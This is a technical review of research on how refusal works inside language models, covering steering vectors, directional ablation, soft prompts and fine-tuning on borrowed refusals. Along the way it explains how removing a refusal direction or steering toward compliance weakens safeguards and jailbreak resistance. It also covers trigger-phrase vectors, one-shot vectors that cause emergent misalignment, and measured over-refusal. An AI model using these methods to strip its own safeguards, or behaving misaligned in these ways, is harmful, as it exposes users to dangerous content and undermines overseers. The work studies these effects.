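At strength 100, the vectors are almost bound to give similar results, since any vector that reliably causes refusal will make the model refuse everything at a high enough strength. The results at strength 10 are better evidence of a shared trade-off, because accuracy was between 82.5% and 87.0% for all 11 vectors. At strength 30 the results differ more, with over-refusal ranging from 38% to 82%. But the vectors that caused more over-refusal produced very little extra refusal of harmful prompts, so using them at a lower strength would have worked better. The choice of vector mostly determines how much strength it takes to make the model refuse everything.

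The low over-refusal at strength 10 is odd, because the unsteered model should start at 50% and a push toward refusal is unlikely to lower it. In a similar series of tests on Llama-3-8B, the unsteered model refused 44% of harmful prompts and 26% of benign ones. The labels that defined the four groups probably don't match those that scored the responses, so comparisons between vectors are more reliable than comparisons with the unsteered model.

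The vectors differ far more in the reasons the model gives for refusing than in how often it refuses. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied that it has no body when steered with the vector for unsupported requests, and objected on moral grounds when steered with the crime vector. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify 25 responses per vector by the reason given. On Gemma, the reason usually matched the kind of prompt used to create the vector. The match was weaker on Llama and Qwen-7B, where safety was the most common reason (48% and 64%) even with the vector for prompts that treat the model as human.

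They also rewrote the prompts behind some vectors, keeping the subject but changing the likely reason for refusal. Turning safety prompts into requests for things the model can't do raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Turning safety prompts into unclear requests had no such effect, perhaps because the model still refuses a clearly harmful request on safety grounds when it is vague.

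### What remains when the safety direction is gone

Adding a vector shows that it can cause refusal. To find out whether refusal depends on that direction, researchers remove it from the activation h:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and h · r measures how far the activation extends along it. Joad and colleagues removed a safety-derived direction from Gemma and tested the model on sets of 47 prompts that it had previously refused. It still refused at most 15% of the prompts in each safety set, but 34% to 45% of those in the sets about missing abilities and information.

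A model can still refuse some requests after the safety direction is removed. Suppose the safety direction is (1, 0), a dangerous request moves the activation by (5, 0), and an unanswerable one moves it by (1, 4). Removing the safety direction sets the first number to zero. This erases the whole effect of the dangerous request but leaves (0, 4) from the unanswerable one, which may be enough to cause a refusal. The cosine similarity between (1, 4) and the safety direction is 0.24, close to the 0.23 that Joad and colleagues measured between the WildGuardMix vector and the vector for prompts that treat the model as human.

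However, more than half of the non-safety refusals disappeared, so the kinds of refusal must have something in common. Llama and Qwen still refused between 11% and 49% of the non-safety prompts after the same treatment. Those figures are harder to interpret because Gemma had refused these prompts, but Llama and Qwen may have answered some of them even before the treatment.

Directions built from mixed examples also suggest a common component. In the main results for Gemma, removing a direction built from any single set of examples undid at most 14.1% of refusals, while removing one built from a mixture of all 11 sets undid 81.1%. The contrast is less clear in the appendix, where the 81.1% belongs to a stricter selection of examples and a plain mixture averaged 45.8%. For Qwen, the 87.1% credited to the mixture matches the figure for a direction built from WildGuardMix alone. The selection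 of examples may therefore matter as much as their variety, which would fit the large differences Bodin and colleagues found between selections from the same data.

### Why different vectors have similar effects

Joad and colleagues looked for the common component with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list of learned directions, called features:

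h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each z measures how active that feature is. Nearly all the z values are zero. Many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as a request to transcribe audio. The autoencoder for Gemma has 16,384 features. To find those related to refusal, the researchers scored each feature by the share of refused harmful prompts on which it was active minus the share of answered benign prompts on which it was active. A feature active on 80% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones would score 0.7.

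In a middle layer, 893 features ranked among the 1,000 top-scoring features for all 11 sets. A smaller number ranked that high for only one or a few sets, and these matched particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with an average of only the top ten features for a set also raised both refusal and over-refusal. This suggests that the 11 vectors combine many of the same features in different proportions, which would explain how they can point in different directions and still have similar effects.

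The figure of 893 is an uncertain measure of the shared core's size because most sets use the same pool of benign prompts, which makes their lists more alike. A sparse autoencoder also activates few features at once, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many with little connection to refusal. The feature names also call for caution because GPT-4 wrote them from examples, and it labeled one feature as relating to harmful public messages in one dataset and to unsupported media in another.

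*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a small, direct test of style-specific features in the same Gemma model. Activating one group of 250 features made the model refuse to explain how to learn Spanish, on the grounds that languages are "potentially dangerous". Activating another group made it reply that a language model can't personally learn anything. But the groups caused refusals on only 8 and 7 of 50 harmless questions, so they affected how the model refused more reliably than whether it refused.

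*What Drives Representation Steering?* traces how a vector's effect spreads through a model, comparing a difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors, one that makes given responses more probable and one that favors a preferred response over its opposite. For each vector, the researchers identified a circuit, a subset of the connections between the model's components that carries most of the effect. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. The circuits for different vectors overlapped by about 90%, even though the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, whereas a random circuit twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

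Steering toward refusal mainly changes what information the model takes from the words in a request, while the model still draws on much the same words. In a transformer, attention scores determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and value vectors determine what information it takes from them. When the researchers held the attention scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness on average. It lost 64% when they did the same with the value vectors.

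The vectors also keep most of their effect when 85% to 96% of their numbers are set to zero, and some of the same numbers matter in the vectors from all three methods. This supports the idea that very different vectors can work through the same circuit. But all three vectors concern refusal of harmful requests and act at the same layer, so the result does not show that refusals over missing information use that circuit too.

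### How many directions does refusal need?

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* asks how many directions are needed to control refusal in both senses, causing it and preventing it. Let S_add(k) be the share of responses that are coherent refusals after steering with k directions, and S_abl(k) the share that are coherent and no longer refuse after the removal of k directions. The steering dimensionality of refusal is the number t at which both scores stop improving:

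S_add(k+1) ≥ S_add(k) and S_abl(k+1) ≥ S_abl(k) for k < t

S_add(k) ≈ S_add(t) and S_abl(k) ≈ S_abl(t) for k ≥ t

Control must also be reliable at t, since a score can stop improving while it is still poor.

The researchers studied safety refusals using 200 contrasts between harmful and harmless requests. One direction was enough on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and further directions added little. More than one way of extracting the direction worked, so "one-dimensional" doesn't mean only one vector works.

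The experiment on refusal in general used 200 harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion, each paired with a refusal and an affirmative answer. Even five directions did not control refusal reliably. On Llama, adding more than three directions brought little further improvement. Removing them failed to suppress refusal in any of the four test settings, which ranged from plain harmful requests to harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything. On Qwen, removing them changed refusals but also made many responses incoherent. Removing the safety directions had little effect on refusals that followed an instruction to refuse everything.

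It is unclear which model wrote the contrasting responses. Gemma-4-31B wrote the questions, and "the model" then wrote five refusals and five affirmative answers to each, but the description doesn't specify whether this means Gemma or the model under study. The appendix gives the prompts for generating questions and judging responses but doesn't identify the model either. The same model apparently wrote both sides of each pair, so its general writing style should largely cancel out. But if that model was Gemma, the vectors come from Gemma's way of refusing, which may differ from the target model's.

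The comparison between the two kinds of refusal is also confounded by where the vectors were extracted. The safety vectors come from prompts alone, while the general vectors come from the last token of a prompt followed by a complete response. Ye and colleagues found that vectors taken before the response worked better than vectors that included it. Five directions may have failed because general refusal is complex, or because the decision to refuse is hard to detect at the end of a finished refusal.

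On safety, this study agrees with Joad and colleagues that one direction can control refusal, that several different vectors can do the job, and that removing a safety direction leaves other refusals partly intact. The findings seem to conflict on refusal in general, where Joad and colleagues describe a single control knob and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* finds five dimensions too few. Most of this conflict comes from a difference in tests. Joad and colleagues describe what happens when researchers add a vector, whereas steering dimensionality also requires that removing the directions prevents refusal. A model can have several mechanisms that are each sufficient to cause refusal, so blocking one does not prevent it.

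Non-safety refusal also means something different in each study. Joad and colleagues use requests that a model can't sensibly fulfill, while the dimensionality study tests refusals that follow an explicit instruction. Neither study shows how well a vector for one kind of refusal would control the other.

### Judging a request harmful and declining it

All these vectors may also mix the decision to refuse with an assessment of the request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguish the two by recording activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. They chose these points because models refused harmful requests much less often without the formatting tokens, which suggests that the decision to refuse sometimes forms at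 those tokens.

The model's mistakes help show whether its activations are grouped by the harmfulness of a request or by how the model responds to it. At the end of the instruction, they were grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer had activations close to those of refused harmful requests, and wrongly refused harmless requests resembled answered harmless ones. At the end of the whole input, the activations were grouped by behavior, with wrongly answered harmful requests closer to answered harmless ones. A model's activations can therefore indicate that a request is harmless even when the model refuses it.

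Zhao, Huang and colleagues computed a harmfulness vector at the earlier point and a refusal vector at the later one. In Llama 2, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone were not enough to show that the vectors do different things.

The researchers therefore designed a test in which the harmfulness and refusal vectors should have opposite effects. They described a request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the unsteered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness vector changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector leaves it at "No". The conference slides also show a request to make a bomb, for which the unsteered model answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness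 vector or adding the refusal vector changes that answer to "No".

The harmfulness vector produces an affirmative word that no refusal would begin with, which is strong evidence that it affects the model's assessment of the request. The result for the refusal vector is harder to interpret. The vector may only make negative words more likely, as the bomb example suggests, in which case the model would answer "No" about the cake whatever its assessment. Answering "No" to a question is also different from declining to answer it. The test does show that the refusal vector does not work by making requests seem more harmful.

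This suggests another possible explanation for why the steered Gemma model in Arditi and colleagues' work refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The vector may have made the request seem dangerous to the model. Or it may have made the model begin a refusal, which it then likely continued with a safety warning because most refusals in its training probably had one. An invented reason is therefore weak evidence that the model's assessment of the request changed.

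One result from Joad and colleagues fits less well with a clean separation. In Gemma, they compared the usual vector, which contrasts refused harmful requests with answered benign ones, with a vector that contrasts refused benign requests with answered benign ones. Both vectors contrast refusal with compliance, but only the usual one also contrasts harmful with harmless content. The similarity between the two was about 0.1, even though the activations came from the formatting tokens, where refusal should dominate. So the usual vector may contain a good deal of harmfulness even at those tokens.

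### Changing the manner on purpose

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, try to keep harmfulness out of the refusal vector by comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers. They also build a vector for the manner of refusal. A model receives the same harmful requests under two instructions, one asking for a bare refusal and the other for a refusal with a reason and a safe alternative. The difference in average activation gives an "alternative" vector, and the researchers remove the part of it that lies along the refusal vector:

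v′_alt = v_alt − [(v_alt · v_ref) / (v_ref · v_ref)] v_ref

If the refusal vector is (3, 0) and the alternative vector is (1, 2), removing the alternative vector's component along the refusal vector leaves (0, 2). During generation, the software steers only if the input's activations align on average with refusal. It starts with a strong push toward refusal, then gradually weakens that push while strengthening the one toward an alternative.

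Steering changed Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate by no more than 1.2 percentage points on any of four benchmarks of harmful requests. On AdvBench, for example, the rate fell from 93.5% to 92.3%, while the share of responses that both refused and offered an alternative rose from 12.9% to 79.0%. Compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts stayed at 93.6%. So steering can change how a model refuses with little effect on how often it refuses. Qwen2.5-7B, which already offered alternatives to most harmful requests, showed almost no gain.

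Changing how the model refused still reduced safety. Across the four benchmarks, safe alternatives on Llama rose from 22.4% to 61.1% of responses, but the share of alternatives containing unsafe material also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because the steered model also offered many more alternatives, unsafe ones rose from about 2% of all responses to about 13%. A refusal that goes on to offer an alternative has more chances to reveal something harmful, and a simple count of refusals misses this.

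Making the vectors perpendicular also did not make their effects independent. With the push toward refusal fixed, tripling the strength of the alternative vector lowered the refusal rate from 86.1% to 80.2%. Perpendicular vectors can still affect the same behavior because later layers can combine them.

### Steering against over-refusal

Developers may also want to steer the other way, so that a model answers more harmless requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five methods for this on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They adapted the methods to preserve justified refusals, in most cases by including examples of refused harmful requests when building the vector. They then tested the steered models on a set of harmful requests, both with and without a jailbreak attached.

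Steering Llama-8B with a difference-in-means vector raised its compliance with requests that only look harmful from 84% to 92% on one benchmark and from 43% to 58% on another. The share of safe responses fell slightly on plain harmful requests, from 97% to 93%, but fell from 55% to 27% when jailbreaks were added. One method removes the part of the over-refusal vector that lies along justified refusal, much as Kwon and colleagues do with their alternative vector. With this method, the share of safe responses under jailbreaks still fell to 30%. General knowledge and mathematics scores mostly changed little, so testing only those and plain harmful requests would have missed the large drop in safety under jailbreaks.

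All the models became easier to jailbreak, but by different amounts. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* reports a relative loss of safety under jailbreaks of 35% to 55% for Llama-8B but only 8% to 16% for Llama-3B, which was the most resistant before steering. A likely cause is that jailbreaks bring the activations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 3, and the signal is 6 for a plain harmful request but 3.5 for both a disguised harmful request and a harmless one that sounds dangerous. If steering lowers the signal by 1, the plain harmful request falls to 5 and is still refused. The other two fall to 2.5, so the model stops refusing the harmless request but also answers the disguised harmful one.

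*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a less selective effect. Steering toward compliance reduced refusal of plain harmful requests in every model tested, including the relatively resistant Llama-2-7B-Chat, because the vector affected harmful and benign requests alike. A vector meant to make models write in JSON also lowered refusal, though by less. So even a vector intended only to change style can affect which requests a model refuses, and needs testing on harmful requests too.

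## What can a trained prompt or a trained vector learn from a few examples?

A steering vector computed by subtraction makes little use of a response's wording. Training uses the wording much more, because an optimizer adjusts a prompt or a vector until the target model assigns a high probability to every word of the response. The model's weights stay fixed, so everything learned has to fit into the small set of numbers that make up the prompt or vector.

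### Training the input instead of the model

Before doing anything else, a language model converts each token of its input into a vector called an embedding. Prompt tuning places m extra vectors in front of the embeddings of the user's request x:

[p₁, …, p_m, E(x₁), …, E(x_n)]

Together, the extra vectors form the soft prompt P. They don't have to match any real word, although they can start out as the embeddings of a written instruction, an option that *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes. At each training step, the software runs the model on the soft prompt, a request and the given response y, and computes

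L(P) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | [P; x], y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the loss of supervised fine-tuning with P added to the input. The optimizer changes only the numbers in P to lower the loss. After training, the software puts the same P in front of every request. In *Sysformer* (2025), by contrast, a small trained network adapts the embeddings of the system prompt to each request.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses a soft prompt of 50 vectors. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the soft prompt has 204,800, or about 0.003% of the model's parameters. Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), this takes L × n × d numbers for L layers, n vectors per layer and d numbers per vector. With 50 vectors in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, that is about 6.6 million.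 A steering vector for the same model has 4,096.

### What a safety prompt changes

A written safety prompt might help a model recognize harmful requests, or it might only make the model more likely to refuse. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both ideas on eight chat models with 7 billion parameters each. They used GPT-3.5 to write 100 pairs of harmful and harmless questions that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They recorded each model's activations at the last input token, with and without a safety prompt.

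The harmful and harmless questions already formed separate groups without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both groups in a similar direction, toward activations that go with refusal, and did not noticeably separate them further. Llama-2-chat, for example, refused 4% of the harmless questions without a safety prompt and 21% with its official one.

Zheng and colleagues then turned the written prompt into a soft prompt and trained it in two ways on the same 200 questions. The first was ordinary prompt tuning, on responses that the target models themselves had given earlier in the study. The second ignored the wording of responses and worked on the activations. Let f(h) measure how strongly an activation h points toward refusal, with h₀ the activation under the written prompt and h_P the activation under the soft prompt. The main loss is

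−log σ(f(h_P) − f(h₀)) for a harmful question

−log(1 − σ(f(h_P) − f(h₀))) for a harmless one

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lowering this loss moves harmful questions toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Measure | Written prompt | Soft prompt trained on responses | Soft prompt trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
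| Compliance with harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct | 9.8% | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliance with harmful requests, AdvBench | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| The same AdvBench requests with a jailbreak | 13.3% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Wins against an older model on ordinary instructions | 62.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% |

Training on responses improved on the written prompt on average, but the model's ordinary answers got worse. Llama-2-chat, one of the safest models, also became less safe. It complied with 27% of the jailbroken requests after ordinary prompt tuning, compared with none under the written prompt and 2% with no safety prompt. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to narrow training data. Unfamiliar wording is an unlikely cause, since the training responses came from the target models.

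Another test supports the idea that these models mainly needed a push toward refusal. When they dropped the refusal loss and trained the prompt only to separate harmful from harmless questions, compliance with harmful requests stayed at 7.8% and 10.0% on the two benchmarks, close to the written prompt's figures. The trained vectors also hardly moved. For 18 of the 24 soft prompts trained on activations, the real words nearest to the vectors were exactly those of the original written prompt.

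### Whose refusals train the prompt?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, come closest to comparing a target model's own responses with those of other models. They collected answers to 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests from a model working under three different instructions. They then trained a soft prompt to make refusals of the unsafe requests more likely, compliant answers to them less likely, and answers to the safe requests more likely. A second soft prompt learned to favor compliance. During generation, the software computes a score for each possible next token under both prompts and subtracts part of the second score from the first:

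s = s_safe − α · s_opposite

For most target models, the training responses came from a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned without safety examples. To test whether it mattered which model wrote them, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained prompts for that Llama 2 model on its own responses, on those of a similar Llama 3 model and on those of Guanaco. Averaged over three benchmarks, 94.7% of the Llama 2 model's answers were harmless when the prompt was trained on its own responses or Llama 3's, and 94.3% when it was trained on Guanaco's. With the Llama 3 model as the target, the averages were 99.3% with its own responses, 98.3% with Llama 2's and 97.0% with Guanaco's.

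They conclude that the prompts capture a general behavior of rejecting or accepting harmful requests, rather than particular texts. The result is consistent with that conclusion but is weak evidence for it. Scores this high leave little room for differences. They also reflect two prompts working against each other, so the effect of the refusal prompt alone could be larger or smaller. The two Llama models had also learned instruction following from the same dataset, so their refusals may have sounded similar.

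Arif and colleagues use a source model more directly. They made two copies each of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and fine-tuned one, the target model, on ordinary instructions and the other, the source model, on refusals. The target models answered 68% to 70% of 320 harmful HarmBench requests. They then trained a soft prompt for each target model, first on safe refusals and then on pairs in which the source model's refusal was the preferred response and the target model's harmful answer the rejected one. The harmful-response rate fell to zero on all three models.

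But the prompt may have taught the models to refuse everything. All the training requests were harmful, and the evaluation measured only harmful responses and fluency. The fluency figures are also hard to believe. In all three cases, the target model with its soft prompt and the source model have the same perplexity to four decimal places, even though they word their refusals differently in the published examples.

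In their work on toxic language, the target model wrote fluently after training on the source model's responses alone, but it remained almost as toxic as before. Given a safe and a toxic response to the same prompt, it favored the safe one about as often as chance. That changed only when training explicitly rewarded the safe response over the toxic one. So a soft prompt can learn to reproduce acceptable responses without learning to prefer them over toxic ones.

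For toxicity, the source model can come from another family. A Llama 2 target produced at least one toxic response to 18.3% of prompts with a detoxified Llama 2 as the source, 8.3% with Aya-23, and 5.0% with Llama 3. However, the sources may differ in safety as well as writing style, and the results seem sensitive to the setup. A Llama 3 target with a Llama 3 source has a toxic rate of 23.3% in this comparison and 45.8% in the main results.

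No study appears to have trained soft prompts on a target model's own refusals and on another model's, tested each prompt by itself, and measured both over-refusal and harmful responses. It is therefore still unclear whether the target model's own responses make better training data for prompt tuning than another model's.

### Does the behavior have to be there already?

Soft prompts may learn refusal easily because the target model already knows how to refuse. In the experiment by Arif and colleagues, a short written instruction alone lowered Llama-3-8B's harmful-response rate from 68.0% to 28.1%. Even a soft prompt that started from random numbers made about 94% of Mistral's responses safe after training, compared with 98% for one that started from a written instruction. For toxicity on Llama 2, the soft prompt that started from random numbers reached only 34%, compared with 82% for the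 one that started from an instruction.

A few ordinary tokens can have a similar effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studies a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. When its response began with an apology, it refused safe requests as well as unsafe ones. Two openings that used the word "Okay" and differed only in punctuation and spacing produced harmful-response rates of 42.4% and 0.2%. These openings are too short to specify which requests are harmful or how to answer them, so the model must be drawing on patterns it learned earlier.

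A model can learn something new through a trained vector, but what it learns is narrow. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) gave a Qwen model four numbers and asked it to predict the four outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The model could not have seen this task before, and at first only 0.1% of its answers even had the right format. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a single vector on examples of the task and added it at one layer.

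The vector reached an R² of 0.39 on new inputs like those in training, meaning its predictions explained 39% of the variation in the correct answers. This was better than a simple linear formula (0.27) but far worse than fine-tuning (0.92). Adding 0.5 to every input lowered the vector's score to 0.11, and spelling the input numbers out in English lowered it to −0.13, which is worse than always giving the average answer. Vectors had similar limits on counting letters, a task the model could already do, though badly. The best vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, but it got no answers right when the count was higher than any in training.

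These tasks had tens of thousands of training examples, whereas Zheng and colleagues changed refusal with 200 questions. This difference would be expected if training for refusal mostly brings out a behavior the model already has.

### When an adapter amounts to one vector

Researchers often fine-tune a model with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. An adapter can affect each input differently, but Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that, on several tasks, it has much the same effect as adding one constant vector. Dubiński and colleagues build on this finding.

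In one experiment, Gemma 3 12B learned to prefer either safe or risky options through an adapter in a single layer, trained on 288 multiple-choice questions. On an unrelated passage about poetry, the adapter changed the layer's output in almost the same direction at nearly every token. A vector trained from scratch did slightly better than the adapter on new questions, although its cosine similarity with the adapter's direction was only about 0.5.

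A constant vector could even make the model choose the risky option only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The vector probably changes what the model attends to in the earlier text, so that it picks up information favoring risk from the trigger when the trigger is present. A refusal vector might in principle learn to depend on the request in the same way. But accuracy was much worse when the model had to behave normally without the trigger, and a useful refusal vector would have to leave responses to harmless requests unchanged.

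### Learning from a single example

In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Jacob Dunefsky trained four steering vectors for Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each on a single example. In each example, a user asks for web server code and the response contains code that would compromise the server. Dunefsky then asked the steered model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. When the question was what it would do as ruler of the world, 2 to 27 of 100 responses mentioned surveillance, depending on the vector, compared with none from the unsteered model. Fine-tuning on insecure code can have a similarly broad effect.

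The training response was code, but at moderate strength these vectors also produced harmful answers in ordinary English on other subjects, so they did more than copy surface style. One example cannot describe such a broad tendency, so the model must already have linked malicious code with other kinds of harm. The link was only partial, and many steered responses remained harmless.

Greater strength did not make the broad tendency more reliable. When Dunefsky increased the strength of one vector, the model began to write code and talk about hacking in reply to the question about ruling the world. Dunefsky suggests, very tentatively, that a weak vector adds only what fits the question, while a strong one overrides the question with the content of the training example. If refusal vectors behave the same way, a refusal that seems general at one strength could become a stock apology at another.

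The four vectors also differed considerably, with cosine similarities to one another between 0.22 and 0.37. Their similarity to a vector trained on a hostile sentence in plain English was only about 0.1. As with refusal, different directions can produce related behavior.

Whether a single vector generalizes seems to depend more on what the model has already learned than on the vector's size. Dunefsky and a commenter on the post suggest that a single vector generalizes because it is too small to memorize its example. But the random-network vector was also a single vector, and it failed on slightly altered inputs, so small size is not enough.

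Steering toward malicious code often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky added a second vector trained to reduce refusal. Used alone, this second vector changed the model's answers to a harmless question about gender roles. The word "nurturing" appeared in 26 of 100 responses with the vector and in none without it.

These results make it plausible that one refusal could yield a vector that causes refusal on many topics, but they aren't evidence that the vector would teach the model when to refuse. Training on a single refused request doesn't favor "decline harmful requests" over "decline everything" or "begin with an apology", because all three make the training response more likely. To rule out the last two, the training data would also need harmless requests with helpful answers and refusals in more than one wording.

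### Trained vectors against prompts and adapters

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, compare trained vectors with written prompts and light fine-tuning. They test how well each method gets a model to work a concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into its response, rather than to refuse. They use 72 pairs of responses for each concept. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one contains the concept, and GPT-4o mini wrote that one.

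Let y be the ordinary response, y_c the one with the concept, |y| and |y_c| their lengths in tokens, and π_v the probabilities with the vector added. Training increases the difference

Δ = (β / |y_c|) log π_v(y_c | x) − (1 / |y|) log π_v(y | x)

where β = max(log π(y | x) − log π(y_c | x), 1)

The weight β grows when the unsteered model assigns a much lower probability to GPT-4o mini's response than to the ordinary one, so training gives more weight to unfamiliar text. A second term trains the model to favor the ordinary response when the software removes the vector's direction.

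A model judge scored responses from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, obedience to the instruction and fluency. The combined score penalizes a low score on any of the three. LoReFT, in the table, is a lightweight fine-tuning method that edits activations with small trained matrices. The results for the two smaller models come from one of the two layers tested.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
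|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Trained vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

Difference-in-means vectors scored only 0.297 on the 2B model and 0.322 on the 9B model, so training helped a lot for these concepts. Written prompts still worked best on the three larger models. LoRA and LoReFT may have done poorly on those models partly because Wu, Yu and colleagues did not search the training settings exhaustively.

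Trained vectors worked better than written prompts when a user tried to undo the steering. In one test, the model had to avoid a behavior, such as including a telephone number, while the user told it to ignore its system prompt. On Gemma-3-27B, a written prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275 and a trained vector scored 0.734. Larger models follow instructions better, including instructions to disregard earlier ones, but a user's instructions can't remove a vector.

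All this training used off-policy responses. Wu, Yu and colleagues think examples written by the target model might make training smoother, but they have not yet tried them.

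## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on another model's refusals?

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can teach the model far more than a single vector can, but it can also do more damage. A model fine-tuned on another model's refusals usually refuses more harmful requests, but it often gets worse at mathematics, science and programming. Researchers call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax, a term Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025. A common explanation is that the model has to imitate text it would not have written itself.

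### What the loss rewards

Fine-tuning lowers −log π(y | x) for each prompt x and given response y. If a source model q writes the responses, the average loss on a prompt is

L = −Σ_y q(y | x) log π(y | x) = H(q) + KL(q‖π)

where KL(q‖π) = Σ_y q(y | x) log [q(y | x) / π(y | x)]

H(q), the entropy of the source model's responses, measures how varied they are. Training the target model cannot change H(q). It can only lower the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the target model gives every response the same probability as the source model. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the target model therefore takes on the source's reasoning style and failure modes along with its refusals.

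Suppose that two models always refuse a certain request, and that each has only two ways of doing so, "I cannot help." and "Sorry, no." The target model uses the first 90% of the time and the source model uses it 10% of the time. The divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The two models make exactly the same decision, yet fine-tuning would keep changing the target model's weights until its wording matched.

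In a long response, most of the training signal may have little to do with refusing. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-token predictions of Qwen3-0.6B with and without a safety instruction, using 500 harmful prompts. The predictions differed most within the first ten tokens of the response, and the gap faded after about 30. Fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, so a refusal that comes with several hundred tokens of reasoning mainly trains the model to write the rest of the text.

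### The distance to a refusal

The target model in that example already refused every time. If it usually answers the request, fine-tuning has to change both its decision and its wording, and Lee and colleagues separate the two. Let p be the target model's distribution before training, and α the total probability it gives to responses that a safety filter accepts. Let p⁺ be the same distribution restricted to the accepted responses and rescaled to add up to 1. For any distribution r that contains only accepted responses,

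KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺)

This holds because p = αp⁺ for every accepted response, so log(r/p) = log(r/p⁺) − log α. The term −log α comes from accepting only safe responses, and it is the same whoever writes them. The other term is zero only when r equals p⁺, the distribution of the target model's own responses after filtering.

Suppose the target model gives the two refusals a total probability of 0.2, split 0.9 to 0.1 as before. Training it on its own filtered responses must move it a distance of −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats. Training it on the source model's responses, split 0.1 to 0.9, must move it 1.61 + 1.76 = 3.37 nats. More than half of that distance comes from the models preferring different refusals, though both refusals are equally acceptable.

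Collecting the model's own refusals this way is wasteful because the filter would reject four out of five responses. Lee and colleagues instruct the model to refuse, which avoids most of this waste but changes the mix of refusals. If the instruction made the split 0.6 to 0.4, it would add 0.31 nats, for a total of 1.92. The model answers harmless prompts without the instruction, so its filtered answers to those add nothing. Lee and colleagues prove that the model's own data is closer overall whenever the instruction adds less distance on harmful prompts than the source model's writing adds on all prompts. An outside source whose refusals resembled the target's could still be closer than the instructed model.

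The result is about distributions of responses to the training prompts, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that distance alone does not determine how well the model performs afterward. The result also treats all accepted responses as equally good, so the formula favors a model's own refusals even if they are vague and an outside model's are clear.

### The model's own refusals against borrowed ones

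Lee and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3 models and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are smaller models trained on the output of the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote its own responses to the prompts in SafeChain. The researchers filtered these responses with the classifier Llama-Guard-3 and trained a low-rank adapter on those that remained.

They compared the results with those from several existing datasets. SafeChain has 40,000 examples, with responses from a much larger model. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, which a model judge selected from a larger model's responses.

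In the table, the number before each slash is the safety average (lower is better). It is the mean of the harmful-response rates on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, so a model that refused everything would score 25. The number after the slash is average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science problems.

| Target model | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Own responses |
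|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.22 / 44.95 | 45.27 / 39.86 | 41.92 / 41.69 | 29.65 / 43.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.27 / 64.87 | 37.58 / 60.93 | 25.61 / 65.02 | 17.38 / 64.39 |
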